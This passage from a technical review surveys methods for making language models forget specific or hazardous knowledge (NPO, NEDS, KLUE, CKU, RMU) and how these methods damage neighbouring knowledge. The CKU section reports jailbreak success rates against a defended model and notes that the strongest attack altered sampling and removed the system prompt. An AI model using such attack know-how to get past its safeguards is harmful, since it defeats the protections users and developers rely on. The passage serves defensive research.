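NPO limits damage in general but does not protect any particular fact. To protect specific facts, a developer can add an ordinary prediction loss, −log *π*_θ(*y* | *x*), on a retain set. Zhang and colleagues tested this combination on TOFU, the set of questions about invented authors, with the remaining authors as the retain set. When they trained Llama 2 7B to forget 10% of the authors, only this method kept most of the model's general performance and also passed a statistical comparison with a model never trained on those authors. Up to a point, the retain loss improved forgetting as well as retention. They suspect that this loss preserves the form of an answer while NPO changes the content.

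### Anchoring the facts near the target

A randomly chosen retain set (the facts a model should keep) may contain nothing close to the harmful fact. *GONE* (Dahal, Balasubramaniam and Xiong, 2026) introduced NEDS (Neighborhood-Expanded Distribution Shaping), which draws the retain set from a knowledge graph.

1. Turn the target triple into a question *x* with the answer *y*.
2. Collect facts from the part of the graph around the target, and keep the ten that are most similar to it in meaning. These are the anchors.
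3. Train the model to make *y* less likely while it continues to predict the anchors' answers.

The loss for the target is NPO in a different notation:

$$L_{forget} = -\log \sigma(-\beta h), \qquad h = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_0(y \mid x)$$

where *σ*(*z*) = 1/(1 + *e*⁻ᶻ). The published formula has a misprint that puts the current model in both terms of *h*. That would make *h* always zero and leave nothing to train, but the surrounding text makes clear that the comparison is with the frozen original. The formula also omits the factor 2/*β*, which changes only how strongly this loss counts against the next one.

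Each anchor *n* has its own question, answer and weight *w*ₙ, and the loss is ordinary prediction:

$$L_{anchor} = \sum_{n} w_n \left[-\log \pi_\theta(y_n \mid x_n)\right]$$

Training minimises the sum of the two, with *λ* setting the balance:

$$L_{NEDS} = L_{forget} + \lambda L_{anchor}$$

Suppose the target is (orvite, colour, blue), and the graph also contains tarnite, another invented blue mineral from the same quarry. An easy way to remove the target fact is to make "blue" less likely for every mineral. If tarnite's colour is an anchor, this raises the second loss, so training has to change the answer for orvite without changing it for tarnite.

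Anchors can also work against the removal. In the Flores family, the facts closest to the target were the ones that implied it. NEDS selects anchors by closeness, and Dahal and colleagues describe no check for whether the anchors together imply the target. Without one, training might reinforce facts from which the model can infer the answer it is being trained to suppress.

### How well NEDS works

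Dahal and colleagues also built a benchmark, GONE (Graph Oblivion and Node Erasure), from the public knowledge graphs Wikidata, which holds encyclopedia facts, and ConceptNet. They call it the first unlearning benchmark derived from knowledge graphs, although *Do LLMs Really Forget?* had already used another one, YAGO3-10, for a similar purpose.

A language model wrote several kinds of question for each Wikidata target. If the target is a film's director, the direct question asks who directed the film, and two paraphrases reword it. The inverse question asks which film that person directed. Multi-hop questions use the fact as one step, for example by asking for the director's country. Training uses only the direct questions.

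A final question tests a harmless fact about the same subject, such as the film's genre. To keep these facts far from the target, Dahal and colleagues required a different kind of relation and no path of three steps or fewer between the two answers in the graph.

Replies were scored by ROUGE-L recall, the share of the correct answer's words that appear in the reply in the right order. The forgetting scores below are 1 minus this recall, so higher means more forgetting. Locality is the recall on the harmless facts. The comparison includes AlphaEdit, the editing method that confines its changes to directions protected facts do not use.

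| Model and method | Direct | Paraphrased | Inverse | Multi-hop | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, before | 0.074 | 0.106 | 0.096 | 0.112 | 0.728 |
| NPO | 0.635 | 0.595 | 0.209 | 0.406 | 0.938 |
| AlphaEdit | 0.487 | 0.462 | 0.289 | 0.348 | 0.514 |
| NEDS | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.725 | 1.000 | 0.698 |
| Mistral-7B, before | 0.253 | 0.257 | 0.364 | 0.582 | 0.653 |
| NPO | 0.992 | 0.995 | 0.730 | 0.998 | 0.717 |
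| AlphaEdit | 0.831 | 0.779 | 0.425 | 0.845 | 0.369 |
| NEDS | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.562 | 0.999 | 0.839 |

On Llama, NEDS forgot far more than the other two methods, but NPO kept more unrelated knowledge (a locality score of 0.938 against 0.698). On Mistral, NPO almost matched NEDS on three kinds of question and did better on inverse ones (0.730 against 0.562). NEDS had higher locality than NPO on Mistral, but so did plain gradient ascent, which scored 0.834 without any anchors.

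The multi-hop results on Mistral are less impressive than they look, because even before any unlearning the model's replies contained only about 42% of the right words on these questions. This is odd, since Dahal and colleagues report keeping only questions that the original models could answer.

Locality has a similar problem. The score rose after NPO on both models and after NEDS on Mistral, but retaining existing knowledge can't explain an increase. Training may have changed how the models phrase their answers, which would affect a score based on matching words.

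Two results in the paper's appendix are hard to reconcile with the table. After NEDS, Llama still assigned the right answers to the direct questions an average probability of 0.786, down from 0.943. A model would normally output an answer with a probability that high, yet the table reports perfect forgetting. The appendix also describes a test that replaced some of the anchors with random facts. When all the proper anchors were kept, NEDS scored only 0.062 on direct questions in this test, so the model had forgotten almost nothing.

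That test was meant to show that NEDS tolerates badly chosen anchors. Replacing 80% of them barely changed locality (from 0.882 to 0.894). But this could also mean that graph neighbours protect a model no better than random facts, which would remove the main reason for using a graph. The model forgot so little that there was probably not much damage for any anchor to prevent, so the test does not settle the question.

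The harmless facts in GONE are also too far from the targets to show whether NEDS protects close neighbours. RWKU, an older benchmark about real people, does test neighbours, and NEDS did badly on it. The model's score on the material to forget fell from 79.6 to 50.9, but its score on neighbouring facts fell further, from 90.7 to 57.7. NPO removed less of the target material (69.7) and left the neighbours at 86.7. Dahal and colleagues blame RWKU's lack of a graph structure, which leaves no clear boundary around the target. For this test they used general ability tests as the material to retain, so the neighbours' scores may have fallen because nothing anchored them. That would support the idea behind NEDS, but confirming it would take a comparison with real anchors.

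The paper also concludes that the knowledge was "removed, not hidden", because the model failed on paraphrased, inverse and multi-hop questions without refusing to answer. But these questions test only the model's outputs. According to *Erase or Hide?*, retraining a superficially unlearned model on part of a forget set can bring back other parts of it, and the experiments on NEDS include no retraining.

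### Having the model write the forget set

NEDS requires a graph that already contains the target, but a developer may have only a name, and the training text that mentions it may no longer be available. *Concept Unlearning in Large Language Models via Self-Constructed Knowledge Triplets* (Yamashita, Yamanaka and colleagues, 2025) has the model list facts about the target, then trains it to forget them. The aim is to remove a node such as Harry Potter from the fact graph, along with every edge attached to it.

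1. Ask the original model to describe Harry Potter, and save the sentences it produces.
2. Ask the current model to list triples about him, and discard any that the original model judges to be wrong.
3. Turn each remaining triple into a sentence, and lower the probability of the part after the name, such as "studied at Hogwarts".
4. Lower the probability of the saved sentences, then return to step 2.

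Steps 3 and 4 can use gradient ascent or NPO. The current model writes a new list each round, so facts that survive one round can appear in the next list. The method has no retain set, so how well it protects other knowledge depends entirely on how precise the forget set is.

Yamashita and colleagues measured the result with two tests. In the node test, the model fills in the target's name where it has been hidden in a text about the target, such as a Wikipedia article. In the edge test, the model is given the name and a relation and has to supply the object. They removed 30 real people from each model, one at a time, and compared their method with NPO on the Wikipedia articles. Both tests used only questions that the original model answered correctly, so every node and edge score started at 100%. They measured general ability as the average score on seven other tests, where Mistral started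 at 62.2% and Llama at 57.6%.

| Model and method | Target: node | Target: edge | Other people: node | Other people: edge | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, NPO on Wikipedia | 0.0% | 1.1% | 11.2% | 31.4% | 57.1% |
| Mistral-7B, Concept Unlearning with NPO | 0.0% | 0.0% | 68.9% | 84.5% | 59.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, NPO on Wikipedia | 3.7% | 19.8% | 18.7% | 61.1% | 52.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Concept Unlearning with NPO | 0.0% | 0.0% | 50.9% | 76.8% | 55.4% |

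The target scores of zero are partly a product of the procedure, since Yamashita and colleagues recorded each result at the first checkpoint where both scores reached zero. The more important measure is how much other knowledge remained at that point, and their method did much better than NPO on Wikipedia text. But the "other people" were 20 individuals picked at random, rather than the target's relatives or colleagues. Llama still lost about half of its node answers about these 20 people, and it would probably have lost more about close neighbours.

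The method needed both triples and sentences. In a version with gradient ascent, using triples alone left Mistral's node score for the target at 80.1%. Using sentences alone reduced both target scores to zero, but the node score for other people fell to 17.0%, compared with 69.8% when the method used both.

The models' lists covered only 38% of the relevant triples that Mistral knew and 43% of those that Llama knew. When the researchers told the models which relations to ask about, coverage rose to 88% and 87%. The damage also fell, as Llama's node score for other people rose from 49.3% to 66.9% and its edge score from 70.3% to 85.7%. The longer forget set did less harm, perhaps because training aimed directly at the right facts needs fewer steps to remove them.

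The accuracy of the triples mattered less than their coverage. Only 55% of the triples Llama listed and 69% of those Mistral listed were correct. Having GPT-4o check the lists raised both figures to about 96%, which reduced the damage in Llama but slightly increased it in Mistral.

Applying this to hazardous knowledge would raise problems that did not arise with celebrities. A model with refusal training might decline to write the list, and a good list would be a dangerous document. The developer would also need to know in advance which relations to ask about. Yamashita and colleagues tested the method only on people, both real and invented, and leave procedural knowledge for later work.

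### Training only the neurons tied to a fact

A model can appear to have forgotten a fact when it has only become less likely to give that answer to any question. *FaithUn* (Yang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark designed to detect this. If a model must forget that Tom Cruise is a citizen of the United States, it should also be unable to answer which continent his country is in, but it should still answer correctly that Andy Warhol was American. A method that makes "United States" less likely everywhere would fail the Warhol question.

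FaithUn has 664 basic questions about 200 famous people, drawn from Wikidata. Each basic question comes with paraphrases, plus multi-hop questions, same-answer questions like the one about Warhol, or both. The multi-hop questions, like those of Qian and colleagues, test whether a fact still leaks through its consequences.

The accompanying method, KLUE, tries to avoid the shortcut by training only the MLP neurons that connect the answer to the particular question. For a question *q* with the answer *a*, it first estimates how much neuron *i* contributes:

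$$A_i(q,a) = \max_{l}\left[h_i^{l} \cdot \frac{\partial P(a \mid q)}{\partial h_i^{l}}\right]$$

Here *h* is the neuron's activity at token *l*, and the derivative measures how strongly a change in that activity would affect the answer's probability. A high score could mean that the neuron carries the fact, or simply that it makes the answer more likely whatever the question. KLUE therefore pairs the same answer with *N* unrelated questions *q′* and subtracts the neuron's average positive score on them:

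$$I_i = A_i(q,a) - \frac{\alpha}{N}\sum_{q'} \max\left(0,\; A_i(q',a)\right)$$

Suppose one neuron scores 0.9 for "blue" on a question about orvite's colour and averages 0.08 on unrelated questions. With *α* = 10, the setting in the main experiments, its final score is 0.9 − 10 × 0.08 = 0.1. A second neuron that scores 0.5 on the orvite question and zero on the others has a final score of 0.5, so it ranks higher.

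KLUE then runs gradient ascent with a retain loss, but updates only the top 5% of neurons. In each pass through the data, it skips any fact the model already gets wrong.

Each method in the comparison trained the model until its accuracy on the target questions was at or below 33%, which is chance on questions with three options. The table shows results for Gemma-2 2B. The multi-hop score averages the model's error rate on questions that depend on forgotten facts and its accuracy on questions that depend on other facts.

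| Method | Paraphrases of forgotten facts | Other facts | Same answer, different fact | Multi-hop score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 81.8% | 86.0% | 79.6% | 48.7 |
| NPO | 38.7% | 60.8% | 52.8% | 49.5 |
| Gradient ascent with retain loss | 34.0% | 77.6% | 66.5% | 53.2 |
| KLUE | 36.7% | 83.0% | 74.7% | 58.2 |

KLUE preserved the most knowledge and did best on multi-hop questions, but its score of 58 is still low. A model that correctly answered 80% of the questions it should still be able to answer and 64% of those it should not would get the same score. On three-step questions, the score was 49.7 both before and after KLUE. Gemma-2 9B kept nearly all of its other facts, but Llama-3.2 3B's score on them fell from 87.3% to 77.6%.

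Choosing the right neurons only partly explains KLUE's success. When Yang and colleagues updated every neuron, accuracy on other facts fell only from 83.0% to 81.7%, although the same-answer and multi-hop results suffered more. Updating half of the neurons worked nearly as well as updating 5%. When the researchers kept training on facts the model had already forgotten, accuracy on other facts fell to 75.9%. Much of the protection therefore came from ending training on each fact once the model had forgotten it, which is also the purpose of NPO's shrinking weight.

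The same neuron may serve both sets of facts, which complicates any method of this kind. *CLUE* (2025) found neurons used for both the forget set and the retain set in nearly all MLPs. It trains these shared neurons on both losses at once. Afterwards the two sets had fewer neurons in common, which suggests that training can partly separate knowledge that starts out mixed.

### Freezing the weights that hold useful knowledge

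These experiments all targeted harmless knowledge. NEDS was tested on encyclopedia facts and common-sense associations, Concept Unlearning on real and invented people, and KLUE on celebrities. *Safety Alignment via Constrained Knowledge Unlearning* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2025) introduced the fourth method, Constrained Knowledge Unlearning (CKU), which is the only one of the four whose developers tested it on harmful requests.

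CKU reverses KLUE's approach. It looks for the parts of the MLPs that matter most for useful knowledge and freezes them, so that unlearning can change only the rest. It scores each weight much as Orgad and colleagues did for pruning, but it uses Alpaca, a dataset of ordinary instructions and replies, and ignores whether the weight raises or lowers the loss.

Freezing the top 80% gave the best protection against attacks. Li and colleagues then ran gradient ascent on answers to 520 harmful requests, which they had generated with a model that lacked safeguards. To avoid excessive damage, they limited the loss:

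$$L = \max(0,\; \lambda + L_f)$$

*L*_f is the log-probability of the harmful answers, and training stops once it falls below −*λ*, which is −1.5. The paper's formula adds up the log-probabilities of all the tokens in an answer, but any long answer would then be below −1.5 before training began. The limit makes sense only if *L*_f is an average per token. In that case, training stops when the model gives each token of a harmful answer a typical probability of about 22%. This is a mild change that leaves the model able to produce the answers.

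CKU still made jailbreaks less successful. On Llama-3-8B, it cut the success rate of one family of automatically written attack prompts from 18.7% to 6.0%. CKU had the lowest success rates of the six defences in most tests, although RSFT, a form of safety fine-tuning, did better against another family (1.9% against 2.7%). The most effective attack changed how the model samples its words and removed the system prompt, the instructions that come before a conversation. CKU cut this attack's success rate only from 91% to 69%.

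General ability hardly changed. Llama-3-8B's average score on five tests of common sense, inference and elementary science fell by 0.06 points and still rounds to 61.2%. But none of these tests covers the harmless knowledge closest to the harmful requests, such as the chemistry a student would need, so they measure little of the method's locality. Choosing which weights to freeze also mattered less than the method's design would suggest. In a separate test on Llama 2, average accuracy was 57.9% when the frozen weights were chosen by score and 57.4% when they were chosen at random.

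A larger problem is that the researchers counted an attack as successful whenever the reply contained no phrases typical of a refusal. A model that had lost the knowledge and replied with useless text would count as successfully attacked, while one that kept all the knowledge but refused would not. The results are evidence that CKU makes a model refuse more often under attack, not that it removes harmful knowledge.

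This may be because lowering the probability of a harmful answer makes a refusal the most likely alternative. It would also fit the pruning experiments by Orgad and colleagues, in which a small set of weights supported harmful answers across many subjects. To test whether CKU removes any facts, researchers could compare the model's scores before and after CKU on multiple-choice questions about the same subjects, which it cannot refuse.

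## What edits do to harmless knowledge

Harmful and harmless knowledge often share parts of the fact graph. For example, phishing messages, which appear to come from someone the victim trusts, often include a false deadline so that the victim acts before thinking. A fraudster can use that fact to write a more convincing message, and a company can use it to teach staff to spot phishing. The graph stores the fact as a single triple, (phishing message, common feature, false deadline), so removing it takes the fact away from both.

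Other harmful facts have no harmless use, but removing them can still damage neighbouring facts. The edit to orvite, for example, changed the colour the model gave for a related mineral. A fact's position in the graph partly predicts how much damage its removal will do.

### Facts about popular things

In *The Curse of Popularity* (2024), Takahashi, Kamoda and colleagues tested whether deleting a fact does more damage when its subject has many connections. Nobody can list everything an ordinary model knows, so they trained small models from scratch on two invented graphs, each with 200 entities and 50 relations. In the first, every pair of entities was equally likely to be linked, so most entities had a similar number of connections. In the second, a few popular entities had many connections and the rest had few, which is closer to the structure of real-world knowledge.

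Every entity and relation had five interchangeable names, and each training sentence consisted of three of these names, for a subject, a relation and an object. The models saw only 20% of the possible sentences but learned to complete about 99% of them. Takahashi and colleagues then used ROME to change the object of one fact to a special "deleted" entity. They defined the impact of deleting a fact about subject *s* as the fall in accuracy across the whole graph:

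$$I(s) = acc_{before} - acc_{after}(s)$$

The table shows losses in percentage points.

| Graph | Layers in model | Correlation between edges and impact | Average loss | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 6 | 0.21 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Even | 12 | 0.26 | 0.07 | 0.20 |
| Even | 24 | 0.30 | 0.07 | 0.21 |
| With popular entities | 6 | 0.93 | 0.05 | 0.60 |
| With popular entities | 12 | 0.99 | 0.09 | 1.08 |
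| With popular entities | 24 | 0.75 | 0.09 | 1.13 |

The average deletion did similar damage in both graphs, but the worst deletions did three to five times more damage in the graph with popular entities than in the other. Takahashi and colleagues call these side effects "catastrophic", which is strong for a loss of about one percentage point. Losses could add up over a long forget set, but the researchers deleted only one fact at a time.

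ROME may explain part of the pattern. All facts about a subject share nearly the same ROME key, so an edit can damage more facts when the subject is popular. The impact measure does not separate these facts from the rest of the graph. If they account for most of the loss, a developer would know to check the edited subject's other facts for damage. Either way, a developer choosing which edges to cut could assign a higher penalty to edges that start at popular nodes.

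### Damage at a distance

Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues (2025), in *RippleBench*, measured how far damage spreads from a removed topic. If *U* is a model's accuracy on a concept, *θ* the original model and *θ′* the altered one, the ripple effect at distance *x* from the target is the average loss over all concepts *c′* at that distance:

$$R(x) = \mathbb{E}_{c'}\left[U(\theta, c') - U(\theta', c')\right]$$

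They extracted 584 topics from the WMDP biology questions and, for each topic, found the 1,000 Wikipedia articles with the most similar text. A language model then wrote five questions per article, which gave 352,961 different questions. Distance from a topic is therefore measured by text similarity rather than by steps in a graph.

Rinberg and colleagues tested eight unlearning methods on Llama 3 8B. All eight did the most damage close to the target, and for nearly all of them the damage shrank with distance. The methods differed greatly in how much damage they did farther away. After ELM, accuracy recovered smoothly with distance, but TAR and gradient difference left steep losses at every distance. An earlier evaluation of the same altered models, using MMLU, had reported minimal damage. Where Rinberg and colleagues repeated the test on other models, each method's curve of damage against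 distance was nearly the same from model to model, so a developer could learn a good deal about a method by testing it on a different model.

The models lost much more accuracy on the original WMDP questions than on questions about the closest neighbouring topics. Rinberg and colleagues take this as a sign that unlearning suppresses particular wordings rather than the concepts behind them. But some of the gap may be desirable, because one of the neighbouring topics is virus classification, which most developers would want a model to keep. The benchmark does not label its questions as harmful or harmless, so it cannot distinguish a failure to remove harmful knowledge from success in preserving harmless knowledge.

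Another weakness is that the right answer is B or C for 82% of the questions. Rinberg and colleagues argue that this does not affect comparisons, since every model answers the same questions. That is true only if unlearning doesn't change a model's bias toward particular letters. A damaged model that always chose C would score 44%, but one that always chose A would score 10%.

A model can also represent two facts similarly when they are not close in any graph. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *The Missing Piece in Model Editing*, looked for such cases by checking the facts whose internal representations were most similar to that of the edited fact. They report that even the best editing method they tested severely affected 16.5% of unrelated facts. Re-editing the worst-affected facts to restore them reduced the overall effect by about 55%. A knowledge graph can therefore serve as a list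 of facts to check and repair, even when its edges do not predict which ones an edit will damage.

### Broad topics and specific facts

A fact's level in a hierarchy might matter too. Changing a broad idea should change many facts that depend on it, whereas changing a date should affect little else. Luo, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *KnowledgeSmith*, compared the two cases for both editing and unlearning, which they write as one optimisation problem:

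$$\theta' = \arg\min_{\theta'} \; L_{task}(\theta'; Q^+) + \lambda_{pres} L_{pres}(\theta'; Q^-) + \lambda_{reg} R(\theta', \theta)$$

*Q*⁺ contains the questions whose answers should change, and *Q*⁻ those whose answers should stay the same. The last term limits how far the weights move, and the two *λ* settings balance the terms. In this formula, editing and unlearning differ only in the target for *Q*⁺, which is a new answer for editing and a neutral state with no particular answer for unlearning.

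Luo and colleagues had GPT-4o build three-level graphs for biology, history, economics and physics. For example, "What is the DNA double helix?" is a root question, its effect on molecular biology is intermediate, and the date of its discovery is a leaf. They applied AlphaEdit and an unlearning method called ReLearn to 13 models, using between 1 and 10,000 training examples.

Editing tended to change related facts that should have stayed the same, while unlearning tended to leave facts unchanged that should have changed. When the models answered open-ended questions, changes spread too far in 35% of cases after editing and 15% after unlearning. Unwanted knowledge remained in 20% of cases after editing and 35% after unlearning. The paper's introduction says editing spreads too far mostly at higher levels of the hierarchy, but its results section says this happens at lower levels.

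The paper's main finding is what Luo and colleagues call a consistency–capacity trade-off. A model taught a new capital for France should name that city when asked for France's capital, and name France when asked which country the city is the capital of. As the number of training examples grew, accuracy on direct questions levelled off or fell, while the models kept answering reversed questions according to the old fact. Luo and colleagues attribute this to training data exceeding what a model can absorb. Editing changed the target more strongly than unlearning did, but produced contradictions sooner. Unlearning rarely removed the target completely, though it kept the model's knowledge more consistent.

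The evidence for this trade-off is weak. Edits often work in only one direction, as ROME's do, so some contradictions would appear regardless of the model's capacity. The questions have four options, so guessing would give 25% accuracy, but the plotted accuracies for the three levels range from about 20% to 23.5%. The text still calls leaf-level accuracy "near-perfect". Luo and colleagues also used unlearning to replace facts rather than remove them, so these results are more relevant to correcting a model than to suppressing harmful knowledge.

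### Two uses of one concept

Kale and Harris (2026), in *ConceptGuard*, tested directly whether unlearning can remove the harmful use of a concept and keep the harmless one. They took harmful requests and unsafe replies from an existing dataset and, for each one, had GPT-5 write a harmless request and reply about the same concept. This produced 2,583 pairs covering 68 concepts. The largest groups are cybersecurity, with 302 pairs, and social engineering (the manipulation that phishing relies on), with 219.

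They first trained each model on both halves of the pairs, so that it learned the harmful replies, and then applied an unlearning method. Another language model scored the replies for harm and helpfulness from 0 to 1. For each concept *c*, contextual separation is the difference:

$$Sep(c) = Help(c) - Harm(c)$$

All four methods also trained on the harmless replies to protect them. SimNPO is a version of NPO that needs no frozen copy of the model. RMU pushes the model's internal states in a random direction when it processes harmful text. UNDIAL trains the model on its own predictions, after lowering the scores of the words it should forget.

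| Model version | Harm: Qwen2.5-3B | Harm: Llama-3.1-8B | Help: Qwen | Help: Llama | Separation: Qwen | Separation: Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.33 | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| Trained on both halves | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.52 | 0.59 | −0.13 | −0.06 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.01 | 0.14 |
| SimNPO | 0.23 | 0.27 | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| RMU | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.26 | 0.31 |
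| UNDIAL | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.21 | 0.48 | 0.02 | 0.24 |
| Trained on harmless half only | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.62 |

Gradient ascent made the models less harmful mainly by making them useless. RMU had the best separation on three of the four models tested, and SimNPO was ahead on Qwen2.5-7B (0.41 against 0.37). RMU's separation improved with model size, from 0.26 on the 3B version of Qwen to 0.53 on the 32B version, but the 3B score was barely above the original model's 0.22. On both models in the table, RMU achieved half or less of the separation of a model trained only on harmless replies, which never learned the harmful ones and so had nothing to remove. A model trained to refuse the harmful requests also separated the two uses better than any unlearning method, scoring 0.34 on Qwen and 0.43 on Llama.

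Success depended more on the concept and the model than on the method. On the 3B version of Qwen, every method did comparatively well on anonymity and social media and badly on robotics and surveillance. On Llama, encryption and social engineering were among the best concepts for all four methods. Automation was among the worst, although three of the methods had handled it well on Qwen. A developer therefore can't assume that a concept that is easy to separate in one model will be easy to separate in another.

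ConceptGuard may make separation look easier than it is. GPT-3.5 wrote the harmful replies and GPT-5 the harmless ones, so a model could learn to tell them apart by style. The benchmark also leaves out concepts such as bioterrorism, for which even a request for information may be harmful. Its scores measure only behaviour, and the pruning study by Orgad and colleagues suggests that a method could stop a model from giving harmful answers without removing any of the facts in them.

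### Collapse after a few edits

Some edits damage the whole model rather than just a few neighbouring facts. In *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024) used ROME to teach GPT-J that Elon Musk had acquired Twitter, and the model then produced incoherent text. They also tested every edit in CounterFact on three models, starting from a fresh copy each time. They counted a collapse when perplexity on ordinary text, which was between 37 and 68 before editing, rose above 1,000. A single edit caused a collapse in 77 cases on GPT-2 XL, 85 on GPT-J and 21 on Llama 2 7B. These were fewer than 1% of the edits, too few to stand out in an average.

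In the two GPT models, most of these edits had a single common word as their subject, such as "Canada" or "Minecraft". A flaw in ROME may be the cause, though the pattern resembles the popularity effect. The same researchers later switched to a revised version of ROME that corrects an inconsistency in how it computes keys.

The 107 edits that had broken at least one model did even more damage when applied in sequence. With almost every combination of four editing methods and three models, the model collapsed within 60 edits. Ordinary edits were safer with some methods. On Llama 2, 107 ordinary edits with ROME left perplexity almost unchanged, but the same number with MEMIT raised it from 37 to 100 and lowered accuracy on part of MMLU from 36.9% to 28.3%.

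The usual locality test can miss a model's collapse because it consists of only a few questions unrelated to the edit. After one edit, GPT-2 XL had a perfect locality score, although its perplexity had risen to 6,275 and its accuracy on a two-option common-sense test had fallen to 54.6%, close to guessing. After another edit, the model scored zero for locality but still worked normally.

### Tests that flattered editing

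Much of the same team then questioned whether the edits themselves worked as well as reported. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) used six methods to correct wrong answers from Llama 2 7B, one edit at a time. The edited models gave the right answer 38.5% of the time, compared with about 96% in conventional tests.

Two features of the conventional tests accounted for most of the difference. The tests gave the model the correct earlier words as it produced an answer, so one mistake could not lead to another. They also cut off the reply at the length of the correct answer, which hid anything that came afterwards. On Llama 3 8B, ROME's success rate fell from 95.4% to 47.8% when the model could continue until it stopped by itself. One edited model correctly answered "April 1st" and then added "ends at noon on April 2nd". Conventional tests also reused the exact wording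 of the edit and gave credit for partly correct answers.

These success rates matter less for suppression than for correction, since a model that produces nonsense no longer gives the old answer. The damage to other knowledge matters more. After 1,000 edits in sequence, locality averaged 21.3%. Without GRACE, a method that stores edits in a separate module, the average is about 4%. GRACE had perfect locality but got only about 2% of the edited facts right.

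A developer who has a complete forget set could apply all the edits at once, so editing one fact at a time is a harsh test for this use. MEMIT worked best when it applied all the edits together, but no method that could handle batches got more than 30% of 1,000 edits right.

Newer methods appear to make collapse avoidable. *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) linked collapse to damage in a weight matrix's dominant singular directions, the directions in which the matrix acts most strongly. Its method, REVIVE, protects these directions and substantially preserved general abilities in tests of up to 20,000 edits. *EngramEdit* (2026) is for models that have a separate table of short word sequences. It changes entries in that table and penalises large changes to entries that the model uses often. After 5,000 edits,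 the model kept over 96% of its average score on six general tasks.

### What MMLU misses

A stable MMLU score does not rule out other kinds of damage. Anand (2026), in *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad*, tested how well edited models choose between their stored knowledge and a document that contradicts it. After 1,000 edits by a gentle form of fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-7B still scored 62.75% on MMLU, the same as before. But its accuracy at answering questions from a mixture of correct, outdated and misleading documents fell from 59.2% to 47.1%. These questions were all about facts that had not been edited.

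The exact match on MMLU is weaker evidence than it looks. Anand's reported MMLU scores are all multiples of 0.25 percentage points, as they would be on a sample of 400 questions, so a small loss could easily go unnoticed. Perplexity also rose from 9.8 to 29.0, so a developer who checked it would have noticed a problem.

MMLU detected damage that the editing tests missed. In three of the five combinations of method and model that Anand tested, MMLU accuracy fell to about chance after 1,000 edits, while the edits still appeared completely successful and locality looked normal. A developer therefore needs several tests, including some on knowledge close to the target, which GONE's locality scores do not cover.

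### Harm blocked against ability kept

Most removal methods have a setting for strength, such as the number of training steps or the weight on the forget loss. A stronger setting usually blocks more harm but also reduces the model's abilities more, so a result at one setting shows only one point on that tradeoff. Shkabrii, Plant and Pawelczyk (2026) note in *Forget What Comes Next* that comparing methods at one setting each makes rankings unreliable, because the rule for choosing the setting can determine which method looks best.

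A developer draws the curve by applying the method at several strengths and plotting the share of harmful questions blocked against the share of harmless ability kept. The best combinations form a Pareto frontier, along which blocking more harmful questions always means keeping less harmless ability. According to *Randomized Antipodal Search Done Right for Data Pareto Improvement of LLM Unlearning* (2026), choosing better forget and retain sets can move the whole frontier outward. A developer could then block more harmful questions without losing any more harmless ability.

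The table gives invented results for two methods.

| Harm blocked | Ability kept, method A | Ability kept, method B |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 98% | 90% |
| 80% | 90% | 85% |
| 95% | 40% | 75% |

Method A is better if blocking 80% of the harm is enough, but method B is far better if the developer needs to block 95%. A comparison at 80% alone would favour A without showing how steeply it declines as more harm is blocked.

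A single combined score can hide this difference. *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) multiplies forgetting by retained ability, after adjusting multiple-choice scores for guessing. If the figures in the table already include that adjustment, method A scores 0.80 × 0.90 = 0.72 at its middle setting and method B scores 0.95 × 0.75 = 0.71 at its strongest. These scores are almost equal even though A leaves four times as much harm unblocked.

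Another option is to measure the area under the curve, as Shkabrii and colleagues do. This uses every setting, but it gives weight to settings that a developer would never choose. Joining the points in the table with straight lines gives an average ability of 84% for A and 85% for B, so the two again look interchangeable. It is more useful to decide how much harm a method must block and then compare how much ability each keeps at that level.

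The curve also depends on which questions count as harmful or harmless. *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs* (2025) draws one curve using the wording from training and another using paraphrases, since a method may block only the first. Multi-hop questions are even harder to block, and Qian and colleagues found no method that combined strong forgetting, resistance to indirect questions and preserved ability. Harmless questions closely related to the harmful topic also need their own curve. For phishing, that curve would show how well the model can still help staff recognise a fraudulent message, an ability that could fall sharply while the MMLU score barely changed.

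## How edits compare with general unlearning and refusal training

Knowledge editing needs a list of facts to edit, and it may be impossible to write a complete list for a subject such as biological weapons. The two main alternatives don't need one. General unlearning uses ordinary text about the subject, and refusal training uses examples of good replies. Researchers have compared editing with both, but rarely on hazardous knowledge and not always with the same training data.

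### Disrupting a whole topic

Li and colleagues introduced RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning) together with the WMDP questions, and Shkabrii and colleagues call it one of the most widely used unlearning methods. RMU trains the model so that hazardous text moves the residual stream at one layer towards a fixed random vector, while keeping the residual stream for ordinary text as it was before training.

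If *h*(*t*) is the residual stream at token *t* in the model being trained, and *h*₀(*t*) is the same state in a frozen copy of the original, the two losses are

$$L_{forget} = \mathbb{E}_{x \in D_f}\left[\frac{1}{|x|}\sum_{t \in x} \|h(t) - c\,u\|^2\right]$$

$$L_{retain} = \mathbb{E}_{x \in D_r}\left[\frac{1}{|x|}\sum_{t \in x} \|h(t) - h_0(t)\|^2\right]$$

*D*_f and *D*_r are the two sets of text, and |*x*| is the number of tokens in a text. The vector *u* has length 1, and RMU draws it at random once and then keeps it. The number *c* sets how long the target is. Training minimises

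$$L = L_{forget} + \alpha L_{retain}$$

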